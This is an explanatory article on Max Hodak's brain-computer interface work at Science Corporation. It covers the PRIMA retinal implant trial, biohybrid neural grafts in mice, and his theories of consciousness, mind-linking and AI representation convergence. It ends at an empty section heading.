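# Max Hodak on brain-computer interfaces, consciousness and advanced AI

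## Hodak's work: a retinal implant and brain implants with living neurons

Max Hodak is an American engineer and entrepreneur who builds brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read signals from the nervous system, write signals into it, or do both. As a student at Duke University, he worked in the laboratory of Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist whose monkeys learned to move robotic arms with signals from their brains. He later founded Transcriptic, a robotic laboratory that biologists could operate over the internet. In 2016 he co-founded Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, and was its president until 2021, when he left and started Science Corporation. Science sells a retinal implant, PRIMA, and is developing a brain implant that carries living neurons. The company has raised more than $900 million, according to *Max Hodak’s brain-computer interface for ‘form vision’ raises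 $400m* (Dina, 2026). Its latest round, in November 2026, reportedly valued it at $3.5 billion.

Hodak also writes and speaks about consciousness and artificial intelligence. He regards BCIs and AI as separate technologies that are advancing at the same time. He thinks work on AI leads to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work), while work on the brain could lead to machines that have experiences. Much of that argument depends on what implants can do, and so far the evidence consists of clinical results for one product and some early experiments in mice.

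### Restoring the signal instead of curing the disease

Hodak pictures the brain as a computer sealed inside the skull. It connects to the world through 12 pairs of cranial nerves, which serve the eyes, ears, nose and face among other things, and 31 pairs of spinal nerves, which serve the rest of the body. Sights and touches reach the brain as electrical pulses along these nerves, and signals for movement leave the same way. An engineer who can send the right pulses along the optic nerve therefore doesn't need to repair the eye. This picture is slightly oversimplified, since hormones and drugs also reach the brain through the blood, but it describes sight, hearing and movement well.

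Hodak uses this to argue for neural engineering over drug discovery. A drug developer has to work out why cells are dying, find a molecule that interferes, and hope that it does no harm elsewhere in the body. An engineer can supply the missing signal without knowing why the cells died, so one device might work for several diseases. PRIMA is mainly used for age-related macular degeneration, but Science is already testing it in people with Stargardt disease, an inherited condition that destroys the same part of the retina.

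Geographic atrophy, the advanced form of macular degeneration that PRIMA treats, fits Hodak's argument because the two drugs for it, pegcetacoplan and avacincaptad pegol, can only slow the damage, as Retinal Physician notes. But Hodak's examples are all successes. Argus II, an earlier retinal implant, was implanted in more than 350 people before its maker, Second Sight, stopped supporting it and left them with hardware that nobody would service. Some drugs also work very well. In the "wet" form of macular degeneration, injections that block a growth factor control the disease and often improve sight without an implant.

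Newer biological treatments also weaken the contrast. Eyewire reported lasting gains in visual acuity after a single transplant of OpRegen, a therapy made of retinal support cells, in people with less advanced geographic atrophy. The companies behind the therapy presented that result, which comes from a small early trial. Krader's *MCO-010 Optogenetic Therapy for Vision Restoration* describes durable improvement in retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the retina's light-sensing photoreceptors, after one injection of a gene therapy that makes surviving retinal cells respond to light. Like Hodak's implant, MCO-010 does not address why the photoreceptors died, so it supports his point about restoring the signal but undercuts his point about needing a device to do it.

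A prosthesis can replace dead cells only if the cells downstream of them survive. PRIMA could not help people with glaucoma, for example, because glaucoma kills the cells of the optic nerve. The engineer therefore has to know which cells have died, even if the reason they died doesn't matter.

### How PRIMA works

Geographic atrophy affects more than five million people worldwide. It destroys the photoreceptors at the centre of the retina, which people use to read and recognise faces, but usually spares the edges. A person with the advanced disease can often walk around a room but cannot read a letter.

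PRIMA replaces the lost photoreceptors with a chip. A camera on the glasses films what the wearer is facing. A pocket-sized processor prepares the picture and can enlarge it. A projector in the glasses then sends the picture into the eye as 880-nanometre near-infrared light. Human photoreceptors barely respond to that wavelength, so the projection does not disturb the wearer's remaining side vision.

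The light falls on the implant, which a surgeon has slid under the dead patch of retina. The implant measures 2 by 2 millimetres and is 30 micrometres thick, thinner than most human hairs. Its surface holds 378 pixels, each a tiny solar cell that produces a current when light lands on it. The current excites the bipolar cells just above, the neurons to which photoreceptors normally pass their signals. According to the website Science-Based Medicine, the bipolar cells then stimulate ganglion cells as they normally do, and the long fibres of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve. Because the light delivers power as well as the picture, the implant needs neither a battery nor a wire through the wall of the eye.

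Hodak explains the choice to stimulate bipolar cells with cell counts. By his figures, the eye has about 150 million photoreceptors, 100 million bipolar cells and 1.5 million optic nerve cells (ganglion cells). The number falls by a third from photoreceptors to bipolar cells, then by a factor of almost 70 from bipolar cells to the optic nerve, and most of the retina's compression of the image happens in this second step. Circuits in the retina turn raw brightness into signals about contrast, edges and motion, and different ganglion cells carry different signals. Stimulating bipolar cells lets the retina do much of this coding, whereas a device that stimulates ganglion cells has to imitate a code that nobody fully knows.

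The figures are rough (textbooks usually put the optic nerve nearer one million fibres), but the argument still holds with that number. PRIMA's picture still isn't sharp, because each pixel excites many bipolar cells at once, including some that normally signal light and others that normally signal dark.

Daniel Palanker, a physicist at Stanford University, developed the retinal implant, and the French company Pixium Vision turned it into a product and began its main clinical trial. Rani (2024) reported in *Science Corporation acquires retinal implant from Pixium Vision* that Pixium sold the intellectual property and related assets to Science in April 2024. Science had until then focused on its own implant, the Science Eye, which combines a gene therapy with an implanted light source and acts on the optic nerve cells, after the retina has compressed the visual signal.

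### What the trial found

Most of the evidence on PRIMA comes from a single trial, PRIMAvera, at 17 sites in five European countries. Holz, Le Mer, Muqit and colleagues (2025) reported the one-year results in *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They measured sight in logMAR, a scale for letter charts on which 0 is normal vision, higher numbers are worse, and each step of 0.1 is one line of five letters. Participants needed an acuity of 1.2 or worse, roughly 20/320, to enter. Success meant an improvement of at least 0.2, or two lines, 12 months after surgery.

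Surgeons implanted 38 people. A year later the team could test only 32 of them, because three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable. Of the 32, 26 reached the target (81%, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 93%). When the team statistically estimated results for the six missing people, the figure was 80%. Counting all six as failures would give 26 of 38, or 68%.

The average gain was well above the target. Science Corporation's *Science Corp. Announces European Commercial Launch of PRIMA* reports 25.5 letters, about five lines, though a later company release gives 24.5. Someone who entered the trial at the 1.2 limit and gained 25.5 letters would see at about 20/100 with the glasses on, which is enough to read large print but far from normal sight.

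Holz and colleagues counted 26 serious adverse events in 19 people, half the participants. Twenty-one of the events came within two months of surgery, and all but one of those cleared up within two months of starting. These patients already depend on their natural peripheral vision, and its average acuity was the same after the implant as before.

The trial had no control group. Everyone received the implant and knew it, and the researchers compared each person's score with their own earlier score. Practice, effort and magnification can all raise a score on a letter chart. PRIMA's glasses magnify, so a test with the glasses on measures the combined effect of the implant and the magnification. These factors seem very unlikely to explain the whole result, because the photoreceptors in the treated area were dead and a gain of five lines is large. They could explain part of it, and a trial that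 gave a comparison group equally good magnifiers and equally long training would show how much. Science paid for the study jointly with a British public research centre at Moorfields Eye Hospital. Modern Retina (2026) disclosed that Frank Holz, the study's lead author, is a consultant to Science.

Science Corporation's *Science Corp. Announces Long-Term (36 Months) Results of PRIMA BCI Clinical Trial* (October 2026) reports that the mean gain had risen to 29 letters and that 14 of the 18 people tested had gained at least three lines. It also reports only three serious adverse events after the first year. Hodak took the figures to mean that the device works better at three years than at six months. That may be true, since people may keep learning to use it, but only 18 of the original 38 participants were tested. If those who benefited least were more likely to stop attending, the average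 would rise even if nobody's sight had changed. The results do support the more modest conclusion that the implant can keep working in a human eye for three years.

PRIMA received its CE mark, the approval that European law requires, in time for a commercial launch in July 2026. The mark covers 30 countries. As of November, surgeons were implanting it in Germany, with Italy, France and the United Kingdom to follow, according to BigGo Finance's *Science Corp Raises $400 Million at $3.5 Billion Valuation* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet approved it. Science has filed under the Humanitarian Device Exemption, a route for rare conditions, and expects to launch in the United States in the first half of 2027. Macular degeneration is common, but according to Dina, the company persuaded the FDA to count only people with the advanced disease in both eyes. Under this exemption,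 a company has to show that a device's probable benefit outweighs its risks, but does not have to prove effectiveness to the usual standard, so approval by this route would leave the question of a controlled trial open.

### The biohybrid interface

The retina is convenient to work on because a surgeon can slip a chip beneath it without cutting into the brain. To reach neurons in the cortex, engineers have mostly pushed electrodes into the brain, which harms the tissue. *Optogenetic stimulation of a cortical biohybrid implant guides goal directed behavior*, by Brown, Zappitelli and colleagues, lists the effects: a lack of oxygen around the wound, inflammation, a scar of support cells, and the death of neurons near the probe. The damage also shortens how long the probe can record.

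A few dozen probes in the brain are unlikely to cause a patient noticeable trouble. In Science Corporation's *Biohybrid neural interfaces*, a November 2024 essay, Hodak wrote that destroying 10,000 cells to record from 1,000 can be worthwhile for someone with a serious injury. But he considers probes hopeless for reaching millions of neurons, because each additional probe destroys more of the tissue that the engineer wants to record from.

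His alternative is to send in neurons instead of wires. Technicians load living neurons into a device in the laboratory, and a surgeon lays the device on the surface of the brain. The cell bodies stay in the device while their fibres grow into the cortex and form synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. In the design on Science Corporation's *Biohybrid* page, each neuron sits between a microscopic lamp and an electrode. Engineers have altered the neuron so that light makes it fire, which lets the device write to the brain by flashing the lamp. The device reads from the brain by using the electrode to detect when brain cells have made the neuron fire.

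An early version of the idea dates from 1996, when doctors gave a patient a small glass cone containing chemicals that encouraged the patient's own neurons to grow into it. Hodak calls this the first purpose-built BCI in a human. He proposes working at a larger scale. He estimates that a million grafted neurons, which would fill much less than a cubic millimetre, might form more than a billion synapses, and that the approach could eventually carry as much information as the bundle of fibres joining the brain's two halves. He wants that capacity for medicine and for experiments on the binding problem, the question of how activity spread across many neurons becomes one unified experience. Even with a billion synapses, an engineer would control only a million cells, and the cells' own growth would determine where their fibres connect.

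Foreign neurons also provoke the immune system. Growing a graft from each patient's own cells would avoid this, but Hodak says it would cost more than a million dollars per patient and take many months. Science is instead editing a single line of stem cells that it hopes to use in anyone. The usual method in this field is to remove the surface proteins that immune cells use to recognise foreign cells. However, the immune system would then also overlook the grafted cells if they became cancerous or caught a virus. The safeguard is a gene, called a kill switch, that kills the grafted cells only if the patient takes a particular drug.

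### The mouse experiment

Brown and colleagues, a team at Science that included Hodak, tried a simplified version in mice. They built a scaffold five millimetres square with about 118,000 wells, each wide enough for one neuron, and fixed it to a small glass window. They spun neurons from mouse embryos into the wells, filling about three-quarters of them with roughly 90,000 cells per implant. A virus gave the neurons the gene for a light-sensitive protein. The team then opened the skull and set the window on the cortex with the cells facing down. Three weeks later, about half the wells held visibly living neurons, a high rate for a brain graft. Fibres from these neurons had reached the upper layers of the cortex, and a few had grown deeper.

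To test whether the brain could use the graft, the team trained the mice to report whether a light had shone on the implant. A mouse poked its nose into a central port, the light turned on or stayed off, and the mouse then went left or right to indicate which. A correct answer earned water. The team also tested several other groups of mice on the same task to rule out simpler explanations, such as the mice seeing the light or feeling its heat.

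| Group | Mice that learned the task within three weeks |
|---|---|
| Implant with light-sensitive neurons | 5 of 9 |
| No implant; light-sensitive gene in the mouse's own cortex | 6 of 7 |
| No implant; a gene that does not make cells respond to light | 0 of 4 |
| Empty implant, washed in the virus | 0 of 4 |
| Implant with neurons that lack the light-sensitive gene | 0 of 4 |

The persuasive evidence is that mice learned the task only when light could make their neurons fire, and in the implanted mice those neurons were in the graft. Five of the nine implanted mice learned it, compared with six of the seven mice whose own brain cells responded to light, and the successful mice in both groups took about ten days. The difference in success rates is not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a substantial difference. The team found no explanation for the four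 failures.

The experiment does very little to demonstrate a high-capacity interface, and Brown and colleagues were fairly open about that. The light struck the whole graft at once, so the mouse only had to detect whether it was on or off. In their best sessions, the implanted mice averaged 0.25 bits per second, or one yes-or-no answer every four seconds. Other researchers had already found that a mouse can notice a few hundred neurons firing, and these grafts held tens of thousands, so success on the task doesn't show how thoroughly the graft had connected to the brain. The team thought the signals probably reached the brain through synapses but could not rule out other routes. The implant contained no electronics, and nobody tried to read signals from it.

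The experiment also avoided the problem of immune rejection, because the embryos came from the same inbred strain as the mice that received the cells. The team acknowledged that such embryonic neurons are not an option for patients. When the researchers took implants out to examine the tissue, the scaffolds routinely broke and tore away large pieces of cortex. A kill switch could destroy the cells, but the device would remain in the brain.

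Some evidence on reading from grafted neurons comes from Neuralink, Hodak's former company. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) covers a patent dated 17 November 2026 on neurons grafted to the surface of the cortex. Hodak and his Science co-founder Alan Mardinly are among its 12 inventors. In the work described, 11 mice learned to raise and lower a tone using the activity of grafted neurons, which the researchers watched through a microscope. As a group, the mice beat chance by the third day of training. Writing to the grafts was harder and succeeded in only three of seven mice. Neuralink owns the patent, and its claims include using light to write to a graft and tethering cells to electrodes, which sounds close to what Science is building. Neuralink has not disclosed whether it has licensed the patent to anyone.

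### Plans for human trials

In April 2026 Science Corp. announced that Murat Günel, who chairs neurosurgery at Yale's medical school, would lead its first biohybrid trials in the United States. The Next Web's *Science Corp is preparing to place its first brain sensor* (2026) describes the first device as a pea-sized sensor with 520 electrodes, which surgeons would rest on the brain's surface in people already having an operation, possibly from 2027. The sensor contains no neurons, but TechCrunch's *Max Hodak’s Science Corp. is preparing to place its first sensor* (2026) presents it as groundwork for a later interface that will combine electronics with lab-grown cells. Such a trial can show whether the hardware records safely from a human cortex, but only a device with cells in it can show whether human grafts survive, escape rejection and form useful connections. Hodak told Bloomberg in November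 2026 that he hopes to test one in a person within 16 months, by about March 2028, and that the company has chosen a first disease, which he did not name.

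## How Hodak explains consciousness, and why he thinks implants must test it

Hodak thinks experiments with biohybrid implants could show how brains produce consciousness. He means phenomenal consciousness, or what it is like to see, hear or feel. His December 2025 essay "The binding problem" raises two questions about it.

One question is how activity spread over space and time becomes a single moment. When a dog runs past barking, separate areas of the cortex process its colour, movement and bark, and they don't all finish at the same time, yet a person experiences one dog. Hodak often uses a simpler example from vision. The left hemisphere handles the right half of the visual field and the right hemisphere the left half, but people see one seamless scene. In the interview transcript *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* (2025), he put this down to "some physics that we don't understand yet".

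The other question is what sets the boundary of a single mind. If two people lean their foreheads together, some neurons in one head are closer to neurons in the other than to neurons at the back of their own. Distance alone therefore can't explain why each person's experience includes their own brain activity but not the other person's. QRI's *Binding Problem* treats the two questions as one puzzle with several names, but an explanation of how activity joins together might not explain where the joining stops. Hodak looks for one mechanism that explains both.

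### A theory built on feedback control

Hodak set out his theory in a 2025 talk, "Towards Consciousness Engineering". It starts with the differences between the senses. Nerve pulses from the eye and the ear are much alike, so something else must make seeing differ from hearing. Hodak points to symmetries in the input, which are changes that leave something recognisably the same. A cup stays the same cup when its image slides across the retina, and a tune stays the same tune when a singer starts it on a higher note. Vision and hearing have different sets of symmetries, and Hodak uses those sets to tell the senses apart.

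Ryota Kanai, who runs the Tokyo research company Araya, makes a similar proposal in AI-Phi's *Qualia and Symmetry* and thinks researchers could test it in artificial neural networks. The idea could explain why one sight is more like another sight than like a sound. It doesn't explain why either is an experience at all, because image-recognition software can also treat a shifted cup as the same cup.

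Hodak then distinguishes an object from its representation and its physical trace. If the object is a cup on a table, the representation is the pattern that stands for the cup, and the same pattern could in principle occur in a brain or a computer. The trace is the physical activity that carries the pattern in specific neurons at a given moment.

Neurons are noisy, so a trace will drift or fade unless something holds it steady. Hodak proposes that a feedback controller does this by measuring a state, comparing it with a target and correcting any difference, which uses energy. In his account, activity in many places forms one moment of experience because one controller stabilises all of it, and a mind ends where its controller's influence ends. He thinks electrical rhythms do this stabilising in the brain. Gamma rhythms, at roughly 30 to 100 cycles per second, bind activity within a sense,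 and the slower alpha rhythms, at about 8 to 12, bind the senses to one another.

The most speculative step is a proposed quantum field of qualia, the individual qualities of experience, such as the look of red. A field in physics has a value at every point in space, and physicists describe electrons and photons as disturbances in fields. A field of qualia would make experience part of basic physics instead of a product of brains. It would have to affect neurons to play any part in what people say about their experiences. But physicists have measured the forces on ordinary matter very precisely and have found no sign of an extra force that would matter in a brain.

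Hodak rates his confidence in the theory as "medium-low". In Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2026), he also left open whether consciousness needs new fundamental physics or emerges from known physics. The feedback-control part of the theory could still be correct without the field.

### Thermostats, loops within loops, and brain rhythms

A thermostat also spends energy to hold a state, and few people think it has experiences. Hodak's theory can probably exclude it, because a thermostat stabilises the temperature of a room, not a trace that represents the room. A cell of static RAM, a common type of computer memory, is harder to exclude. Its two small circuits keep each other in the same state, draw power, and restore the voltage when noise disturbs it. The stored bit can represent almost anything, including whether there is a cup on the table. Either each cell has a tiny amount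 of experience or the theory needs another condition, such as a minimum complexity for the representation, and it isn't obvious where to set that minimum.

Brains raise a different difficulty because they contain feedback loops inside feedback loops. Small groups of neurons regulate their own activity, while larger loops regulate whole regions. If every controller has its own border, one head contains many experiences. *Hierarchical consciousness* accepts something like this. In its Nested Observer Windows model, when a driver's mind wanders, one observer in the brain handles the driving while another daydreams. Limiting each head to one mind requires a rule for which controller is conscious. Integrated information theory, a rival account of consciousness, has a rule that only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious. Hodak's alpha rhythms could mark the outermost border,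 but that wouldn't explain why the smaller gamma loops have no experiences of their own.

Loops can also include more than one person. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs constantly correct for each other's movements, but their experiences don't merge. Hodak could reply that a controller has to stabilise brain activity directly, rather than through eyes and muscles, but the theory would then depend heavily on what "directly" means.

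Identifying a controller depends partly on interpretation. *Abandoning functionalism some intuition pumps* describes the general problem that people can interpret one physical system as performing several different computations, and nothing favors one interpretation over the others. Hodak's energy requirement helps because energy use is a physical fact. But physics alone may not determine what a trace represents or what target a controller is holding it to.

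The part about rhythms is the easiest to check, and the idea behind it is old. Hirstein (2008), in *Mindmelding*, noted that most theorists of binding already favoured synchronised oscillations at around 40 cycles per second, which is in the gamma range. Later evidence casts doubt on it. In 2015 Dora Hermes and colleagues, recording from electrodes on the human visual cortex, found that striped patterns produced strong gamma rhythms while some other images, which people see clearly, produced almost none. If gamma rhythms hold a visual experience together, they should also last as long as the experience does. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories that tests rival theories of consciousness against each other, reported in *Nature* that it had not found lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex while people kept looking at a picture, though its electrodes covered only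 part of the brain and could have missed it. Even a perfect match between rhythms and experience would not show that the rhythms control experience, because they might only accompany it.

### Could an implant join two minds?

Hodak's argument that technology could join minds does not depend on the details of this theory. A cable of nerve fibres, the corpus callosum, already binds each person's two hemispheres into one mind. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 with their heads joined, share experiences through a link between their thalami, the deep parts of the brain that relay most sensory signals. Nerve fibres carry electrical pulses, so a radio could replace a severed cable by delivering the same pulses to the same places. A radio could also link two brains that were never connected. In TechCrunch's *After Neuralink, Max Hodak is building something even wilder* (2025),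 he called this "redrawing the border around a brain", perhaps to include four hemispheres, a device or a group of people.

The evidence about the hemispheres comes from people who had their corpus callosum cut to control severe epilepsy. If such a patient sees the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right, only "dog" reaches the left hemisphere, which usually controls speech. The patient says "dog" and may draw a fire with the left hand, but never combines the two words into "hot dog". The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes a woman who held up two fingers of her right hand to show how many seizures she had had. Her left hand then reached over to force the fingers down.

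In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025), Bekir, Hopf and colleagues compared three patients who had lost the whole corpus callosum with one, BT, who kept about a centimetre at the back. In one test, blindfolded patients felt a touch on a finger and had to indicate the place, either on the same hand or on the matching finger of the other hand. In another, patients had to say how many fingers an experimenter held up on their left, which required information to cross to the speaking hemisphere.

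| Patient | Corpus callosum | Touch, same hand | Touch, other hand | Fingers counted on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 4 |
| NR | None | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 5 |
| TJ | None | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| LJ | None | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |

The researchers had expected BT to pass only the visual tests, because the surviving fibres normally serve vision, but he passed the touch tests too. This supports Hodak's argument, since it suggests that a small fraction of the callosum's fibres (Hodak puts the total at about 200 million) can be enough for two hemispheres to work as one. But BT's hemispheres had developed with a complete callosum, and he had nearly six years to adapt between surgery and his first test. An implant between two adults would have to join brains that had never been connected.

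These experiments also measure behaviour, not experience. Bekir and colleagues define "functional unity" as the absence of split-brain symptoms, so their results don't settle whether a split brain contains one subject or two. Researchers also disagree about the behaviour. Yair Pinto and colleagues had reported patients with a fully cut callosum who could respond with either hand to things on either side. Bekir and colleagues found no such unity in their own patients and suspect that Pinto's patients were cueing themselves, with one hemisphere picking up hints from movements the other had started. People born without a corpus callosum usually lack the classic split-brain symptoms, so other connections can evidently take over much of its function.

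The Hogan twins are the closest thing to a natural test of Hodak's idea. By his account, each can see to some degree through the other's eyes, and they can coordinate on tasks without speaking. Yet each seems to have her own inner monologue, and neither mistakes her sister's for her own. There is little published evidence. When the twins were four, Oxford University Press mentioned controlled studies of them on its blog, but in 2026 Hodak still said nobody had studied them in the depth he would like. He wants to know whether one twin's view appears to the other as an extra visual field or as something more like imagination. The twins are now adults and could describe this themselves if they wished.

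Their link also formed before birth. Hodak told Y Combinator that people born with cataracts who had them removed as adults could make no sense of what they saw, because they had missed an early period in which the brain learns to see. An adult brain might have similar trouble with signals from another person's cortex. But he also stresses that adult brains adapt well when they get feedback, so the cataract cases are only a reason for doubt.

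A radio link would be fast enough, because radio waves travel far faster than nerve pulses. Delivering each pulse to the right neuron would be a very difficult engineering problem. The deeper objection is that pulses may not be all that matters. QRI, for example, explains binding by the shape of the brain's electromagnetic field, and a radio that copied pulses from one head to another would not necessarily join the two fields. Hodak's feedback-control theory is much easier to reconcile with a radio link than his field of qualia is, because control loops work over radio, whereas he would need to explain how a quantum field becomes unified across a digital link.

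### Sharing information and sharing experience

Even if all three of Hodak's steps are right about signals, it wouldn't follow that two people share an experience. The thalamus relays sensory signals, so a signal from one twin's eye might reach both brains and produce a separate experience in each. Arena Magazine's *A Quest for Consciousness* describes the twins as having two "copies" of the same experience. Hirstein, by contrast, uses "mindmelding" only for cases in which two people are aware of the same brain state, not a copy. He imagines connecting the perceptual areas of one person's brain to another person's frontal areas, which he thinks produce the sense of self.

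People who truly share an experience might still have separate minds. Cochrane (2020) argues that two people could have some experiences in common without their whole consciousness becoming unified. *When Two Become One* defines a mind merger as requiring originally distinct minds to combine into one unified mind, and nothing Hodak reports about the twins meets that definition.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch expects that two minds would merge suddenly as more fibres connected their brains. In a conversation published by Mind Matters (2025), he predicted that with a few fibres between him and the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, he would still be Christof but would see what Egnor saw. Past some threshold, both men would disappear and one new mind with four hemispheres would replace them. Egnor answered that the Hogan twins were already a natural version of this experiment. The twins show that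 two people can remain distinct when their brains are linked, but their link may fall below Koch's threshold, and nobody knows where that threshold is.

Hodak told Arena Magazine that the twins' case "really reduces" consciousness to "a classical electronic device". He was more cautious with Y Combinator, saying it was an open question whether their link only sends information "in the classical way" or binds their experiences as the two halves of one brain are bound. The more cautious answer is better. The argument shows that linking brains is worth investigating, but it assumes what an implant would have to establish.

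### Can a theory of consciousness be tested from the inside?

Hodak told TechCrunch that to prove a theory of consciousness, "you have to see it for yourself". He thinks there may be no way to measure from the outside whether something is conscious. Each person knows only their own experience, so researchers would need to connect themselves to other brains or to machines and see what happens. He hopes engineers would eventually learn from this how to build conscious machines.

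Almost every theory that ties experience to the brain predicts that new signals can produce new experiences, so a new experience alone would not confirm Hodak's theory. PRIMA already gives blind people a form of sight without favouring any theory. A useful experiment would test a case where the theories predict different results. Engineers could, for instance, keep the same information flowing between a brain and a device while switching on and off the feedback that stabilises activity across both. If the device's contents entered the wearer's experience when the feedback was on and left when it was off, that would support Hodak's theory and count against theories that require only the exchange of information.

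The wearer must not know when the feedback is on, and Hodak gives a good reason why. When PRIMA users are starting out, researchers can play a tone each time they flash the laser. If they then play the tone alone, the users say they see the flash. People can also be sincerely wrong about why they act as they do. TJ, one of the split-brain patients, couldn't copy a simple block pattern with her right hand and blamed her eyesight. She then built most of the patterns without difficulty with her left hand.

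Someone whose brain is linked to another person's might reasonably find the experience more convincing than any brain scan. Everyone else would still have only a report from a brain that the device has altered. An implant might make someone believe they had shared a mind when they had only received a lot of information about it. Agreement between the two people wouldn't rule this out, since the link could give both the same details. Their reports would be better evidence than ordinary ones because researchers could repeatedly change the connection, hide the changes from both people, and check whether the reports changed to match. Other researchers could then repeat the experiment on themselves, but Hodak's private certainty would add nothing to the public evidence.

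A complete merger would be even harder to interpret. Hirstein argues that nobody can experience another person's entire conscious state, because that would be "me becoming you", with no separate observer left to compare the two. After the link was cut, each person would have only memories of it. Similarly, someone connected to a machine might learn what their brain and the machine experienced together, but not whether the machine experiences anything on its own.

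### What the theory implies for language models

Hodak is agnostic about whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are conscious. He told Arena Magazine it is "not clear to what degree LLMs are conscious". The interviewer, Zaitoon Zafar, suggests that AI research may reproduce intelligence without creating new experiences. She also warns that uploading a mind could quietly extinguish its consciousness, to explain Hodak's reference to a television series about uploaded minds. Neither statement should be read as Hodak saying that today's models have no experience.

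His theory doesn't clearly settle whether language models are conscious either. A typical language model passes activity through its layers in one direction to produce a piece of a word, adds that piece to the text, and starts again. The output feeds back into the input, but this alone doesn't hold the model's internal activity at a target. A model that corrects its own mistakes comes closer to having a controller, but it mostly corrects text rather than the physical trace that carries a representation.

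The chips do contain circuits that spend energy to stabilise physical traces, but each circuit holds only a tiny part of the model's activity. Read literally, the theory might imply that a data centre has billions of separate specks of experience and no single subject that spans a conversation. Whether a model had a unified experience would also depend on the hardware. Two machines could run the same model and give identical answers, but only the one whose circuits stabilised activity across the whole network would have a unified experience, and nobody could tell which one it was by talking to them.

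## Artificial intelligence, the brain and the case for merging

Hodak thinks language models are intelligent in much the same way as brains, whatever they experience. He told Y Combinator that ten years ago, people in his field expected AI researchers to learn from neuroscience, but neuroscientists have mostly learned from AI instead. The inferotemporal cortex, a region of the brain, holds a kind of map on which each object, such as a vase or a zebra, has its own place. Neuroscientists can describe that place with a long list of numbers. AI models also turn pictures and sentences into long lists of numbers, and Hodak says the maps inside them look a lot like the brain's. He takes this as a sign that AI research is "on the right track" and that language models are more than autocomplete.

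### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)*, Hodak cited *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that as AI models grow larger and more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learned from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the paper's analogy, photographs and sentences are both shadows of one world, and a good enough model of either should recover that world's structure. Huh and colleagues expect this because many representations work for one easy task but few work for thousands of tasks at once, so more capable models have fewer ways to differ.

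Huh and colleagues measured similarity using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed closest to it, and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to its caption. The score is the average share of the ten that match, so 1 means perfect agreement, and two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Better language models scored higher, but the highest scores only reached about 0.16, or between one and two matches out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong or weak agreement. Hodak's statement that different models "converge to the same representations" goes further than their results, which show only similar representations.

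Later tests have narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can make models look alike. Larger models use longer lists of numbers, which tend to match better by chance on some measures. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. The team corrected for both effects by shuffling the pictures and captions to remove any real relationship, then measuring the similarity that remained. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure that compares the whole map, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply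 in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the wider trend, so they consider the question open.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found a more serious problem. With only 1,024 pictures, two models may both put a car next to a truck because there is no closer match. When the researchers searched 15 million pictures, the agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision model might now match a car to one in the same pose, while the language model matches it to a caption about the same make. Pairs of models that both worked with pictures, or both with text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain the whole gap. Recent language models, ranked by reasoning and knowledge tests, also did not continue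 the original trend.

These results weaken the claim that pictures and text lead to one representation much more than the claim that different vision models resemble each other. Hodak's example from the brain is visual, so the better comparison is between a vision model and the visual cortex. Huh and colleagues cite work that finds substantial similarity between the two, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence, including with the brain, as "overwhelming". But Gröger and colleagues point to studies in which the choice of measure changed which models looked most like the brain, so the broad finding of similarity is much better supported than any precise claim about how similar they are.

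### What the similarity means

Hodak says the models are learning "something kind of deep about the universe". A less dramatic explanation is that they may resemble human brains because they have learned how humans divide up the world. People wrote the text and took the photographs used to train them, choosing what to describe and what to put in the frame. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often set out to build systems that think like people. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure but calls the Platonic reading of it unmotivated.

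The similarity counts against a crude version of the autocomplete view. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours roughly as people perceive them. Learning by predicting the next word doesn't limit these models to memorising which words go together. But similar representations are weak evidence of similar intelligence. A model could sort objects just as the visual cortex does and still be unable to plan a shopping trip. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that a match might be a coincidence unless researchers also show how the system uses the representation. AI models' abilities are better evidence that the research is on the right track.

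Hodak cares about similarity because it could make it easier to connect brains to AI models. He says recorded brain activity is "just another latent" to an AI model, meaning another internal code that engineers could translate into the model's own. If two codes have the same structure, a simple formula can convert one into the other. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single linear projection, about the simplest such formula, let a language model answer questions about pictures using a vision model's output. A similar formula might let a language model work with activity from a person's visual cortex.

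Koepke and colleagues' results suggest that such a translation might convey the general idea of a car more easily than a particular car. Engineers could still train a more complicated translator on many examples, provided the implant recorded the details. Matching codes would make an interface easier to build, but engineers may not need them. Hodak describes early experiments in which researchers picked a few neurons and fixed the rules so that one moved a cursor up and another moved it down. The brain learned the rules through feedback.

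### Intelligence and consciousness as separate goals

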